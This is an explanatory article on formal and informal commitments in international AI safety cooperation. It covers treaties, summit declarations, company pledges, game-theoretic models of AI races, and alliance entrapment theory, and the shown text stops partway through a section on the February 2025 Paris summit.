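# Formal versus informal commitments in international AI safety cooperation

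## Kinds of commitment, from treaties to no promise at all

International cooperation on AI safety is joint work by governments, AI companies and research bodies to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They test models, share what they find, and sometimes agree on limits to what developers may build or release. A formal commitment to this work is a promise meant to be legally binding, such as a ratified treaty or an enforceable contract. An informal commitment is a stated promise without legal force, such as a summit declaration or a company's published pledge. Much cooperation takes place without either kind of commitment.

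Britain funds AI safety work but has refused to sign a non-binding declaration on AI. In February 2025 the UK government declined to sign the declaration of a global AI summit in Paris, although signing would have created no legal duty and cost next to nothing. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and left national security aside. Britain was already paying for the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American equivalent at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British one, which implies that Britain spends about $80 million. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's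 expertise to other countries, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records.

### The forms a promise can take

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Conventions, covenants and protocols are all treaties if the states meant to bind themselves. Lawyers infer that intention from the wording, the negotiating history and the formalities around the signing. If the intention is still unclear, the agreement is presumed to be legally binding. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe binding force as the default for significant agreements between states, so governments that want to avoid it have to make that plain. A government can make a treaty without realising it, though Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, regards such cases as highly unusual.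 He cites a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain in which the International Court of Justice held that an exchange of notes amounted to a treaty.

A political declaration is a joint statement that governments do not intend to be legally binding, often issued at the end of a summit. The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War settlement on security and human rights in Europe. Its signatories specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty would be, which signalled that international law did not govern it. A state that breaks such a declaration may face criticism and political retaliation, but other states cannot bring a legal claim against it. The AI recommendations from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, have the same standing. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani,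 Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) classes both as political commitments, addressed to governments and without legal force.

A memorandum of understanding is a written record of what two or more bodies plan to do together. Ministries and agencies like memoranda because they can usually sign them without going to parliament. Most are not meant to bind, although here too the label alone does not determine whether one does. They suit practical cooperation like that described in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), in which the two countries' safety institutes share information on the risks of advanced models and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

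A company pledge is a public statement by one or more companies of what they will or will not do. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, for example, a group of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) pledged to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

When there is no agreement, a government may still publish a testing method, or a developer may hold back a model, because it sees reason to. Neither has promised anything, so either can stop at any time. The phrase "no formal commitment" is broader because it also covers parties that have signed only non-binding texts.

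### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Treaties are the slowest of these forms to take effect, and the signing ceremony that attracts press coverage comes early in the process. By signing, a state normally approves the text and signals that it intends to proceed toward joining, but it is not yet legally bound by the treaty's terms. While it decides whether to be bound, it has a smaller duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

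Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty, after any approval its constitution requires. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve. Ratification can be slow even when both sides want the treaty. On 24 May 2002, the United States and Russia signed a treaty to cut their strategic nuclear weapons. According to Raustiala, the Senate consented the following March, and the Russian parliament approved the treaty in May, almost a year after the signing.

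A treaty enters into force when it begins to bind the states that have ratified it. Treaties among many countries usually require a minimum number of ratifications first, so a treaty can collect signatures for years without binding anyone. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is an example. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and then a wait of three months or slightly more, as Eunews reported when it opened for signature. It therefore still needed four ratifications, at least three of them from member states, because the EU is not one. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan had all signed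 the convention, but it did not yet bind them.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Classifying commitments only as binding or non-binding is crude, because a treaty may be binding yet require almost nothing, and a non-binding text may specify exactly what its signatories should do. Abbott and colleagues therefore measure the hardness of a commitment on three separate scales.

- **Obligation** is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. If it does, other parties can bring legal claims, use legal procedures and seek legal remedies. If it does not, they can only argue and apply political pressure.
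- **Precision** is the degree to which the wording settles what a party must do in given circumstances.
- **Delegation** is the authority that the parties hand to someone else, such as a court, an arbitrator or an international agency, to interpret the rules, apply them, settle disputes or write further rules.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property has precise rules, makes them binding, and gives a tribunal authority to apply them. Most international texts do not combine all three features. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost no authority to anyone. By contrast, states have given the World Bank wide discretion to act, under broad principles that impose little legal obligation on them.

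Vague treaties are common. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer created legal obligations but worded them mostly as general exhortations; the exact rules came two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. The labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement required the parties to "provide for high labor standards", which leaves nearly everything open to interpretation. Drafters can also soften the obligation itself. The charter of the International Monetary Fund requires its members only to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. Abbott and colleagues think such wording is usually deliberate.

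A commitment can also be precise without being legally binding. In their classification, the Helsinki Final Act and many technical standards count as precise but not obligatory. A company pledge can be even more exact. If a developer promised to publish its safety test results thirty days before every release, there would be no doubt about what it had committed to do, but nobody could sue it on that promise alone.

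Precision matters more in international agreements than in domestic law. A domestic legislature can ban "reckless" driving and let the courts work out what reckless means. Internationally there is often no such court, so governments interpret for themselves the vague rules that are supposed to restrain them. Delegating interpretation to a court can therefore partly substitute for exact drafting. But a more precise rule is not necessarily stricter. As Abbott and colleagues point out, a driver who usually does 50 miles per hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

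The three scales also vary separately in AI rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer. It covers provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Only 22 percent of these provisions are in binding law. Three quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, and the definitions appear mainly in guidance and strategy papers, where they have little legal effect. Almost every body set up to evaluate models lacks the power to act on its findings. These rules are domestic, so they are not direct evidence about treaties, but they show that governments tend to write precise language into non-binding documents rather than law.

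Raustiala rejects the idea that obligation is a sliding scale. He holds that an agreement is either legally binding or not, and that talk of "soft law" confuses legal form with how much the parties have promised to change and how they have arranged to monitor and punish breaches. On this view, a demanding declaration is still not law, though a weak treaty is. His approach seems the safer start for sorting AI texts, because it separates questions that the labels "hard" and "soft" combine. Texts can then be sorted more finely on the other two scales. It is also unclear whether officials care about legal form. Abbott and colleagues think the effort states put into wording is a sign that states believe it matters, whereas Raustiala cites a scholar who found that many government officials are unaware of the distinction between hard and soft law, or indifferent to it.

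### Who the parties are

The number of parties to a commitment does not determine its legal form. A multilateral commitment has three or more parties and a bilateral one has two, and either can be a treaty or an informal agreement. The 2002 arms treaty between the United States and Russia was bilateral and binding. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI has the support of 193 countries but is not legally binding.

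States and some international organisations, including the EU, can join treaties, but companies cannot. This is how the EU could ratify the Council of Europe's convention. The Council of Europe (2026) has also signed a framework cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI, but that agreement is not a treaty, whatever its legal force. A treaty affects companies only indirectly, when a government that has ratified it passes or applies domestic law. The EU, for example, has declared that it will implement the convention's rules for private firms through its AI Act.

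Domestic law is the most direct way to bind a developer. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that the AI Act, as an EU regulation, applies to private companies as well as governments without further national legislation, and that individuals can rely on it in ordinary courts. The Act also covers providers outside the EU when their systems affect people inside it. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the non-EU jurisdictions in their sample legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

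Contracts can bind companies too. A government that buys access to a model or gives a developer a grant can require safety testing in the terms and sue if the developer does not do it. A public pledge usually has no other party that can sue to enforce it.

Consumer law still applies to some voluntary pledges. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose public claims mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices, and many other countries have comparable rules on misleading advertising. A developer that falsely tells customers it tests every model before release may face legal action even if no law required the tests. A vague aspiration is much harder for a regulator to act on, which gives companies a reason to prefer loose wording even in voluntary texts. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*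 (2026), for example, the developers undertake to support independent evaluation of their models only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

That November 2026 declaration mixes the categories, since heads of government and company executives signed the same text. It has none of the usual features of a treaty, such as provisions for ratification or entry into force. The list of signatories is also unsettled. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, while the Dutch version, dated a day later, names nine of each and now includes Britain. According to the Canadian page, the statement is still open to endorsement. A treaty would have a depositary to keep the official list.

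The table compares that declaration with six other current instruments. "Checking body" here means a body whose job is to follow up on the promises, and which is either outside the parties' control or run by them jointly.

| Instrument | Form | Parties | Legally binding? | Checking body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU regulation | EU member states; companies active in the EU market | Yes | Regulators and courts |
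| Council of Europe convention on AI | Treaty | 21 signatories, one ratification (October 2026) | Not until it enters into force, and then only on those that ratify | Conference of the parties, once in force |
| OECD Recommendation on AI | Recommendation | 38 members and eight other countries | No | None that can rule on a breach |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Recommendation | 193 countries | No | None that can rule on a breach |
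| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Political declaration joined by companies | Six to nine governments, nine or ten companies | No | None; signatories will explore a "cooperation mechanism" |
| UK–Canada AI security partnership | Bilateral partnership | Two governments, through their safety institutes | Presented as cooperation, not as a treaty | None announced |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul 2024 | Company pledge | Frontier developers | No | None |

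## What a binding promise buys and what it costs

A government that makes a promise legally binding faces worse consequences for breaking it. Other parties can therefore rely on the promise and change their own plans, which is the main reason to make it binding. But those consequences also apply if the government later has a good reason to leave. Much of the research on why states choose one form of agreement over another weighs the benefit of being relied on against the loss of flexibility.

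### Why governments choose informal agreements

In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) called informal agreements the most common and least studied form of international cooperation. A treaty makes a promise more credible because a state publicly stakes its reputation on keeping it. A government that chooses an informal agreement gives up some of that credibility, and Lipson describes what it gains in return.

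An informal agreement can keep concessions secret. Lipson points out that an informal agreement ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so such agreements can cover important subjects. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States publicly promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. A treaty would have brought the private promise before the Senate.

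A government that makes a non-binding commitment can avoid ratification and so act faster. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) describes a long decline of the American treaty process. Presidents turned to executive agreements, which do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements.

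Finally, a state can revise or renounce a non-binding agreement more easily. President Carter signed SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear arms, in 1979, but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. President Reagan thought the treaty legitimised an arms race. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) recounts that he nevertheless announced that the United States would keep to it as long as the Soviet Union did, and that both sides observed its rules for several years. In 1985 Reagan accused the Soviet Union of testing a forbidden missile and reserved the right to respond in proportion, which he could do without formally withdrawing from a treaty.

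The informality was a disadvantage for the Soviet side, since Reagan's statement did not necessarily bind Congress or the courts. Informal bargains also tend to leave the limits of permitted behaviour unclear. American and Israeli intelligence agencies have exchanged information under informal accords that began with a secret agreement in 1951. Each side kept spying on the other, and Lipson notes that it was sometimes hard to tell cheating from what the accords allowed.

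A treaty adds more credibility to some states' promises than to others'. A state known for breaking its word has little reputation left to lose, so other states have little reason to trust its signature unless it offers some further assurance.

### Why states weaken their own promises

States often leave the treaty form, dispute tribunals and monitoring out of their agreements, though these devices make a promise more credible. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, asks why. Private firms usually want their contracts to be enforceable, and states, which have far weaker means of enforcement, might be expected to use every such device. He cites a survey of 100 treaties in which only 20 provided for dispute resolution, and 12 of those were bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors.

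Most international agreements also lack explicit punishment provisions. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, examined a random sample of 234 agreements and found such provisions in a third of them. The share was 46 percent for economic agreements, 17 percent for security agreements and 9 percent for environmental ones. An agreement to limit AI development would probably resemble security and environmental agreements more than economic ones.

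Guzman's explanation is that the penalty for breaking a treaty hurts the state that broke it but gives the injured state little or nothing. When a firm breaks a contract, it normally pays damages to the other firm, so what one loses the other gains. States almost never agree to pay each other damages. A state that breaks a treaty instead loses reputation or suffers retaliation. If Russia broke an arms treaty with the United States, for example, governments everywhere would trust Russia less, but the United States would not be compensated. The penalty is therefore a net loss to the two parties taken together, and they know this when they draft the agreement.

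He illustrates this with two countries that each gain 5 if both comply with an environmental agreement and nothing if both break it. Without a tribunal, the chance of compliance is 50 percent, so each country expects 2.5. With a tribunal, a country that broke the agreement would lose 2 through damage to its reputation. If the tribunal raises the chance of compliance to 60 percent, each country expects 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, less than without it. If it raises the chance to 70 percent, each expects 2.9. The break-even point is about 64 percent.

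The example shows that a penalty helps only when it changes what a state does. It adds nothing if the state would have complied anyway, and it makes the outcome worse if the state breaks the agreement regardless. The argument applies less to a contract between a government and an AI developer, because damages would go to the injured party.

Guzman rejects the common view, shared by Lipson, that states choose non-binding agreements for their flexibility. He argues that each state wants flexibility for itself but wants its partner to be bound, and that a promise either side can easily drop is worth less to both. Flexibility would help only if treaty penalties were severe enough to keep states in agreements they ought to leave, which he considers implausible. States that want flexibility can also make a treaty easy to terminate.

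Guzman's later work with Meyer gives flexibility a larger role. It argues that a state may break a rule because it wants everyone to adopt a better one, and that a non-binding text makes this easier. Such a text suits states that doubt whether a rule will remain desirable, provided the useful departures outweigh the opportunistic ones. That condition could easily hold for technical rules on AI, where a safety test may become obsolete within a year or two. It seems less likely to hold for a limit on what developers may build, since a state could gain a great deal by crossing it.

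A government may also want a penalty to restrain its own country. Koremenos compares this to dieting, where a promise to skip tomorrow's cake is easy to make after a feast but hard to keep the next day. Similarly, a government can make a sincere promise and then come under pressure to break it when its political support changes. A penalty helps offset that pressure. A binding agreement can therefore appeal to a government that trusts its partner but expects to lose the next election.

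### High compliance and shallow promises

States usually keep the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars concluded from this that punishment mattered little. They attributed most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of administrative capacity or events outside a government's control, and recommended advice and technical help as the remedy.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the finding but not the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may now be playing easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they may avoid those they would be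 tempted to break.

Downs and colleagues compare treaties by their depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States usually gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need stronger punishment. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent. Punishing cheating with two periods of higher tariffs is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Even if cheating ends the agreement permanently, the deepest cut that holds is about 37 percent.

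Their evidence from arms control mostly fits this. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, and its limits closely matched what both sides already planned, so it is less surprising that both governments observed the treaty without being bound by it. In trade, enforcement grew stronger as commitments deepened. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade used sanctions only once in its history, because the accused party could block them. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises retaliation unless all members agree to reject it.

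Three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War do not fit so well, because they required deep cuts but had little provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues suggest that the transformation of the Soviet Union made these cuts less of a sacrifice than they appear. This explanation is less convincing for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the two sides signed in 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall fell.

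An agreement's legal form is a poor guide to its depth, which is one reason Raustiala treats the two separately. The US government described the 2002 arms treaty with Russia as codifying cuts that both presidents had already announced. Conversely, the 1988 Basel Accord on how much capital banks must hold was never meant to have legal force, yet many countries wrote its requirements into their banking rules.

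Breaches may still be punished when a treaty has no punishment clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no punishment provisions, although some states have strong reasons to cheat. Koremenos thinks its drafters left them out deliberately, on the understanding that breaches could be punished informally.

High compliance with an AI declaration is weak evidence that the declaration works. A government that promises to fund safety research it has already budgeted for can comply fully without changing its plans. It is harder but more useful to compare what the government did with what it would have done had it signed nothing.

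### A race between two states

A simple example illustrates the trade-off. Two states are developing advanced AI, and every year each state either restrains its development or races. The table gives the yearly payoffs, with state A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states do better if both show restraint than if both race. But in any given year, each gains by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose they have promised each other restraint, and a single breach ends cooperation for good.

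Let *c* be what a state loses by breaking the promise, whether through damage to its reputation, retaliation or a formal sanction. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives a payoff next year relative to the same payoff today.

A state that always restrains gets 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A state that breaks its promise gets 5 − *c* this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 − *c* + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is the better choice when the first total is at least as large as the second. That condition simplifies to:

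*d* ≥ (5 − *c* − 3) / (5 − *c* − 1)

With no penalty, *d* must be at least 0.5. A penalty of 1 lowers the threshold to one third. A penalty of 2 lowers it to zero, because cheating then brings no gain even in the first year. Concern for the future and the penalty are thus partial substitutes, and a state that cares enough about future cooperation will restrain itself without any penalty.

A penalty for leaving an agreement can hurt the state that accepts it, because circumstances may change. Let *p* be the chance that staying in the agreement becomes harmful to the state, and let *L* be its loss from staying, after counting anything it still gains from the other party's restraint. The state can then stay and lose *L*, or leave and incur the penalty *c*, and it will choose the smaller loss. Its expected loss from being bound is therefore *p* times the smaller of *c* and *L*. If *p* is 0.2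 and *L* is 4, a penalty of 1 gives an expected loss of 0.2, and a penalty of 2 gives 0.4. The expected loss stops rising at 0.8, when the penalty reaches 4, because the state would rather stay than incur a larger penalty.

The next table shows the smallest penalty that sustains restraint, and the expected cost of that penalty, for states that put different weights on the future. It uses the same values of *p* and *L*.

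| Weight on the future (*d*) | Smallest sufficient penalty | Expected price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.40 |

A state that leaves the agreement faces the same penalty that makes its promise credible. If two states have *d* at 0.6, a formal promise would only expose them to that penalty, since the prospect of future cooperation already keeps both from racing. With *d* at 0.4, they would be better off bound, because without a penalty they end up racing and get 1 a year instead of 3, while the expected loss from the penalty that prevents this is only 0.13.

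A government that fears entrapment, in the broad sense of being held to a promise that has come to harm its interests, expects a high *p* or a high *L*. It may be right, but that is a reason to refuse only if the penalty is unnecessary or does more harm than the restraint it secures is worth.

Some cooperation involves no temptation to cheat. If two safety institutes both benefit from reporting test results in the same format, neither has a reason to abandon that format once they have chosen it. Guzman and Meyer expect any clear choice to be enough to sustain cooperation in such cases, and a non-binding text may be less work for officials to produce.

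### A model of voluntary commitments in an AI race

In the two-state example, the agreement already exists. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which developers also decide whether to sign.

Two teams race for a large prize, such as market dominance. In each round, a team works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs money. Unsafe work is faster by a factor of *s*, but it risks a disaster that would wipe out everything the team has gained. A team that works unsafely against a safe rival finishes first and takes the whole prize, while teams that finish together share it.

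Unsafe work is *s* times as fast as safe work. If the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/*s*, the two teams do better jointly by both working unsafely, because the extra speed is worth the danger. If the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), safe work is best for them jointly and also prevails without any intervention. Between these values, both teams would be better off working safely, but unsafe work spreads because a safe team loses the prize to an unsafe rival. In the main simulations *s* is 1.5, so this dilemma occurs at risks between about 33 and 78 percent.

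Before the race, the teams can agree to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and a team that signs and then works unsafely can be punished by having its development slowed. Either the other team imposes the punishment, usually slowing itself as well, or an outside institution does. Teams follow one of five strategies:

- sign, work safely and punish a partner who cheats;
- sign and work safely, but never punish;
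- sign and then cheat;
- refuse to sign and work unsafely;
- refuse to sign but work safely anyway.

Teams that sign in good faith work unsafely if the other side refuses to sign. The result depends heavily on this behavior, because it prevents a team from staying out of the agreement and still profiting from its rival's caution.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. At low risk, most teams refused to sign and worked unsafely. In the lower part of the dilemma range, teams that signed and punished cheats became dominant. At higher risk, most teams worked safely without signing. In each case, the common behaviour was close to what was best for the teams as a group.

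Punishing all unsafe work, whether or not a team had signed, gave worse results. When punishment was effective and did little harm to the punisher, it suppressed unsafe work even at low risk, where that work benefited the teams. When punishment did a lot of harm to the punisher, too much unsafe work continued in the dilemma range. Punishment by an outside institution produced much the same pattern as punishment by the other team, and halving the institution's penalty made it less effective at reducing unsafe work in the dilemma range.

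"Voluntary" here means that a team is free to refuse, but once it signs, it faces a penalty for breach. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to impose that penalty. Their result therefore supports formal commitments that parties may decline to join. It offers little support for unenforced company pledges, since even in the model, teams that signed and then cheated could appear when punishment was inefficient.

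The model also includes only the teams' own gains and losses. In a disaster, the reckless team loses its winnings and nobody else is harmed. If accidents also hurt the public, unsafe work would be socially desirable over a smaller range of risks, and letting teams opt out would look less attractive. The teams in the model learn by copying what has succeeded, which suits a market with many races better than a single contest between two governments. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more than two teams but leave agreements among larger groups to future work.

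### Unequal leads, decisive victories and hidden breaches

Neither model gives one side a head start. Suppose state A is ahead in the two-state race and would get 2.5 a year rather than 1 if both raced. Without a penalty, A will restrain itself only if *d* is at least 0.8, while 0.5 is still enough for B. The leader is therefore harder to hold to an agreement. Raustiala makes the related point that powerful states can often shape treaty terms to suit themselves, and that states that would have to change the most are less likely to join.

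The two-state example also assumes that a state that races alone gains only a temporary advantage. If the payoff from racing alone were 10 instead of 5, the threshold for restraint would rise from 0.5 to 0.78. A penalty of 2, which was enough by itself in the original example, would lower the threshold only to 0.71. If the winner could shut its rival out permanently, the rival's threat to end cooperation would no longer deter it. Han and colleagues include a prize that a lone unsafe team takes in full, and their solution depends on punishing the cheat before the race is over.

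Punishment also requires someone to notice the breach, which both models assume. If the other state detected cheating in only one year out of four, the threshold in the original example would rise to 0.8 without a penalty and to 0.75 with a penalty of 2. Governments that cheated in secret would often escape the penalty, so it would fall mostly on those that left openly.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of the major powers' warships from 1923. Downs and colleagues cite a historian's finding that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. American officials knew of or suspected some of the others, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively.

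## Entrapment, and whether it explains refusals to sign AI safety texts

The term entrapment comes from the study of military alliances, where it means that an ally drags a state into a conflict the state would rather have avoided. In a wider sense, it means being held to a promise that has turned harmful. Entrapment in the alliance sense explains almost none of the recent refusals to sign AI texts. The wider sense may explain some of them, though other explanations often fit as well or better.

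### The alliance dilemma

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) considers a state deciding how firmly to support an ally. The state risks abandonment, in which the ally fails to help when needed, and entrapment, in which the ally pulls the state into a war over interests the state does not share. Snyder credits the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum with introducing both concepts, and argues that the steps a state takes to reduce one risk usually increase the other.

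A state that worries its ally will leave can promise more explicitly to fight beside the ally and can back it in its quarrels. The ally then has less reason to look for protection elsewhere, but also less reason to compromise with its enemies, since it expects help if they attack. If a quarrel gets worse, the state may have to fight. It also loses leverage, because the ally no longer believes a threat to withhold support. A weaker promise preserves that leverage and makes the ally more cautious, but the ally may doubt the state's loyalty and come to terms with the enemy.

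How much each side must promise depends on which of them needs the alliance more. Before the First World War, France depended on Russia more than Russia depended on France, so France strengthened that alliance by promising more itself. France had the stronger bargaining position with Britain and could get a firmer commitment from it.

A vague promise gives a state leverage over its ally but deters opponents less than a firm one would. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary before 1914, realised that closer ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany, but he feared losing both partners if he loosened those ties. He warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, but too late to affect German decisions. Historians disagree about whether an earlier decision, either to back France and Russia or to stay out, would have prevented the war.

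Economists would call part of this problem moral hazard. People with insurance may take less care because someone else will bear some of the loss, and an ally with a guarantee may likewise take more risks. A guarantee can therefore make war less likely and still be bad for the state that gives it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprotected country has a 12 percent chance of war over ten years. A guarantee deters its enemies but also emboldens the country, so the chance falls only to 9 percent. The guarantor, which could previously have stayed out of any war, now has a 9 percent chance of having to fight, partly because of how its partner behaves.

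It is hard to measure how much guarantees embolden allies. *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo's 2025 doctoral dissertation, analysed two-country defensive alliances after the Second World War and found that deeper alliances, those with more precise terms and closer military integration, were associated with more conflict. Their members may have taken more risks because they had protection. But states that expect a war also have good reason to form deeper alliances, and the correlation does not distinguish between these explanations.

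### How often allies drag states into wars

*Why Alliances Entangle But Seldom Entrap States* (Kim 2011) argues that entrapment is rare. Entanglement occurs when an alliance obligation brings a state into a dispute. Entrapment is the narrower case in which the ally causes this by adopting a risky or aggressive policy that the agreement did not cover. The paper argues that states foresee this danger and choose partners and draft terms with it in mind. It supports this with an analysis of how states design alliances and with historical cases, rather than a statistical estimate.

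The 1951 defence treaty between the United States and the Philippines is an example of such drafting. Each party commits to meeting an armed attack "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which leaves the American response largely to American institutions. Leppo traces the treaty's vagueness to American worries about instability in the Philippines and tensions in the region. The Philippine government pressed for more precise commitments, like those the United States had given Australia and New Zealand. It won some concessions by dropping demands for larger reparations from Japan.

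Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, searched American military conflicts since 1945 for cases in which an alliance drew the United States into fighting it might have avoided. He found at most five: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He considers even these doubtful. In his account, the United States exploits loopholes, sidesteps commitments that would seriously endanger its interests, and plays its allies' demands off against each other. It also uses alliances to restrain both allies and enemies. But a small country that depends on one protector has much less room to do these things than a superpower with many allies.

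A low count of entrapment cases does not show that the fear is unfounded, because the fear may be one reason the count is low. Governments that fear entrapment may write loopholes or turn down reckless partners, and few of them would then end up trapped. Downs and colleagues found the same selection problem in the record of treaty compliance.

The Philippine negotiations support this reply, since American worries visibly shaped the treaty. But the United States signed it after obtaining more control over the forces in the region and a vaguely worded obligation that it could largely interpret for itself. If AI negotiations work the same way, a government that fears entrapment would first try to weaken the text, and refuse only if that failed. Entrapment therefore does not easily explain why a government would refuse a text that is already vague and non-binding.

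### Three fears about AI agreements

A government might worry that an AI agreement will tie it to a partner's policy or dispute, that it will restrain itself while a rival does not, or that a non-binding text will later become binding. Only the first worry is entrapment in Snyder's sense. The other two extend the concept to promises that have nothing to do with defending an ally.

A commitment can draw a country into a partner's policy or dispute. A country that joined an AI security partnership with the United States, for example, might come under pressure to stop selling chip-making equipment to China. US Vice President JD Vance warned of a related danger at the Paris summit in February 2025. He said that buying cheap technology from the wrong supplier "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to the German broadcaster DW. But he was advising other governments about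 dependence on suppliers, not explaining an American refusal. Moral hazard could also arise if countries promised to help each other after an AI accident, since each might then take less care. None of the texts that governments refused to sign in Paris or Spain contained such a promise.

A state that accepts limits on its AI also risks one-sided restraint, where a rival is free of the limits or secretly breaks them. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue against binding terms on these grounds in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They say America's lead in AI is a matter of national security, and that rivals would use any American limit to catch up or race ahead. They doubt that an agreement would restrain those rivals. Nuclear weapons can be monitored because they need scarce and bulky components, but monitoring AI would probably require deep access to models, data sets and proprietary code,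 which McBride and Thierer think governments and companies are very unlikely to grant. They favour dialogue, but say it would be foolish for the United States to "tie its own hands".

Part of this argument weakens its conclusion. McBride and Thierer write that nations cheat on their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake. If that includes the United States, a treaty would not restrain it for long either, and Beckley's account of how it treats its alliance promises suggests that a treaty might not. The restraint is one-sided only if the United States keeps its commitments better than its rivals do. This is plausible, because American courts, legislators and journalists can expose a breach more easily than their Chinese counterparts, but McBride and Thierer assert this difference more than they show it.

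A non-binding text can harden, or come to work like a binding one, when countries write it into their own rules, as happened with the Basel Accord. Argument alone can have a similar effect. In *The Community Trap*, Schimmelfennig (2001) explains why the European Union agreed to admit the former communist countries of central and eastern Europe even though several members expected to lose from it. Western European governments had said for decades that their community was open to all European democracies. When the applicants and their supporters cited this, reluctant governments could not openly object without looking hypocritical. They could delay and bargain, but they did not block enlargement. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment.

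The same could happen with AI. If a government signs a statement that advanced models need independent testing, campaigners can quote it when someone proposes a law. Precise wording would probably make this easier. In a survey experiment, Leppo found that students at the University of Georgia expected breaking a precise alliance agreement to harm a state's reputation more than breaking an imprecise one. But this only works if the government cares about looking consistent. EU members had to keep dealing with one another in a close community, whereas the signatories of a summit declaration may have much weaker ties.

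### Paris, February 2025

The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* describes the non-binding declaration as a text about narrowing digital divides and making AI transparent, safe, trustworthy and sustainable. Sixty countries signed it, including China.

The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that the US objected to the declaration's wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI". The best evidence of American thinking is Vance's speech to the summit, which Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) transcribes. Vance said that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and that his administration planned to keep America's lead in AI. He complained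 about EU rules on online content and data protection. Of reports that foreign governments might put more pressure on American technology companies, he said, "America cannot and will not accept that."

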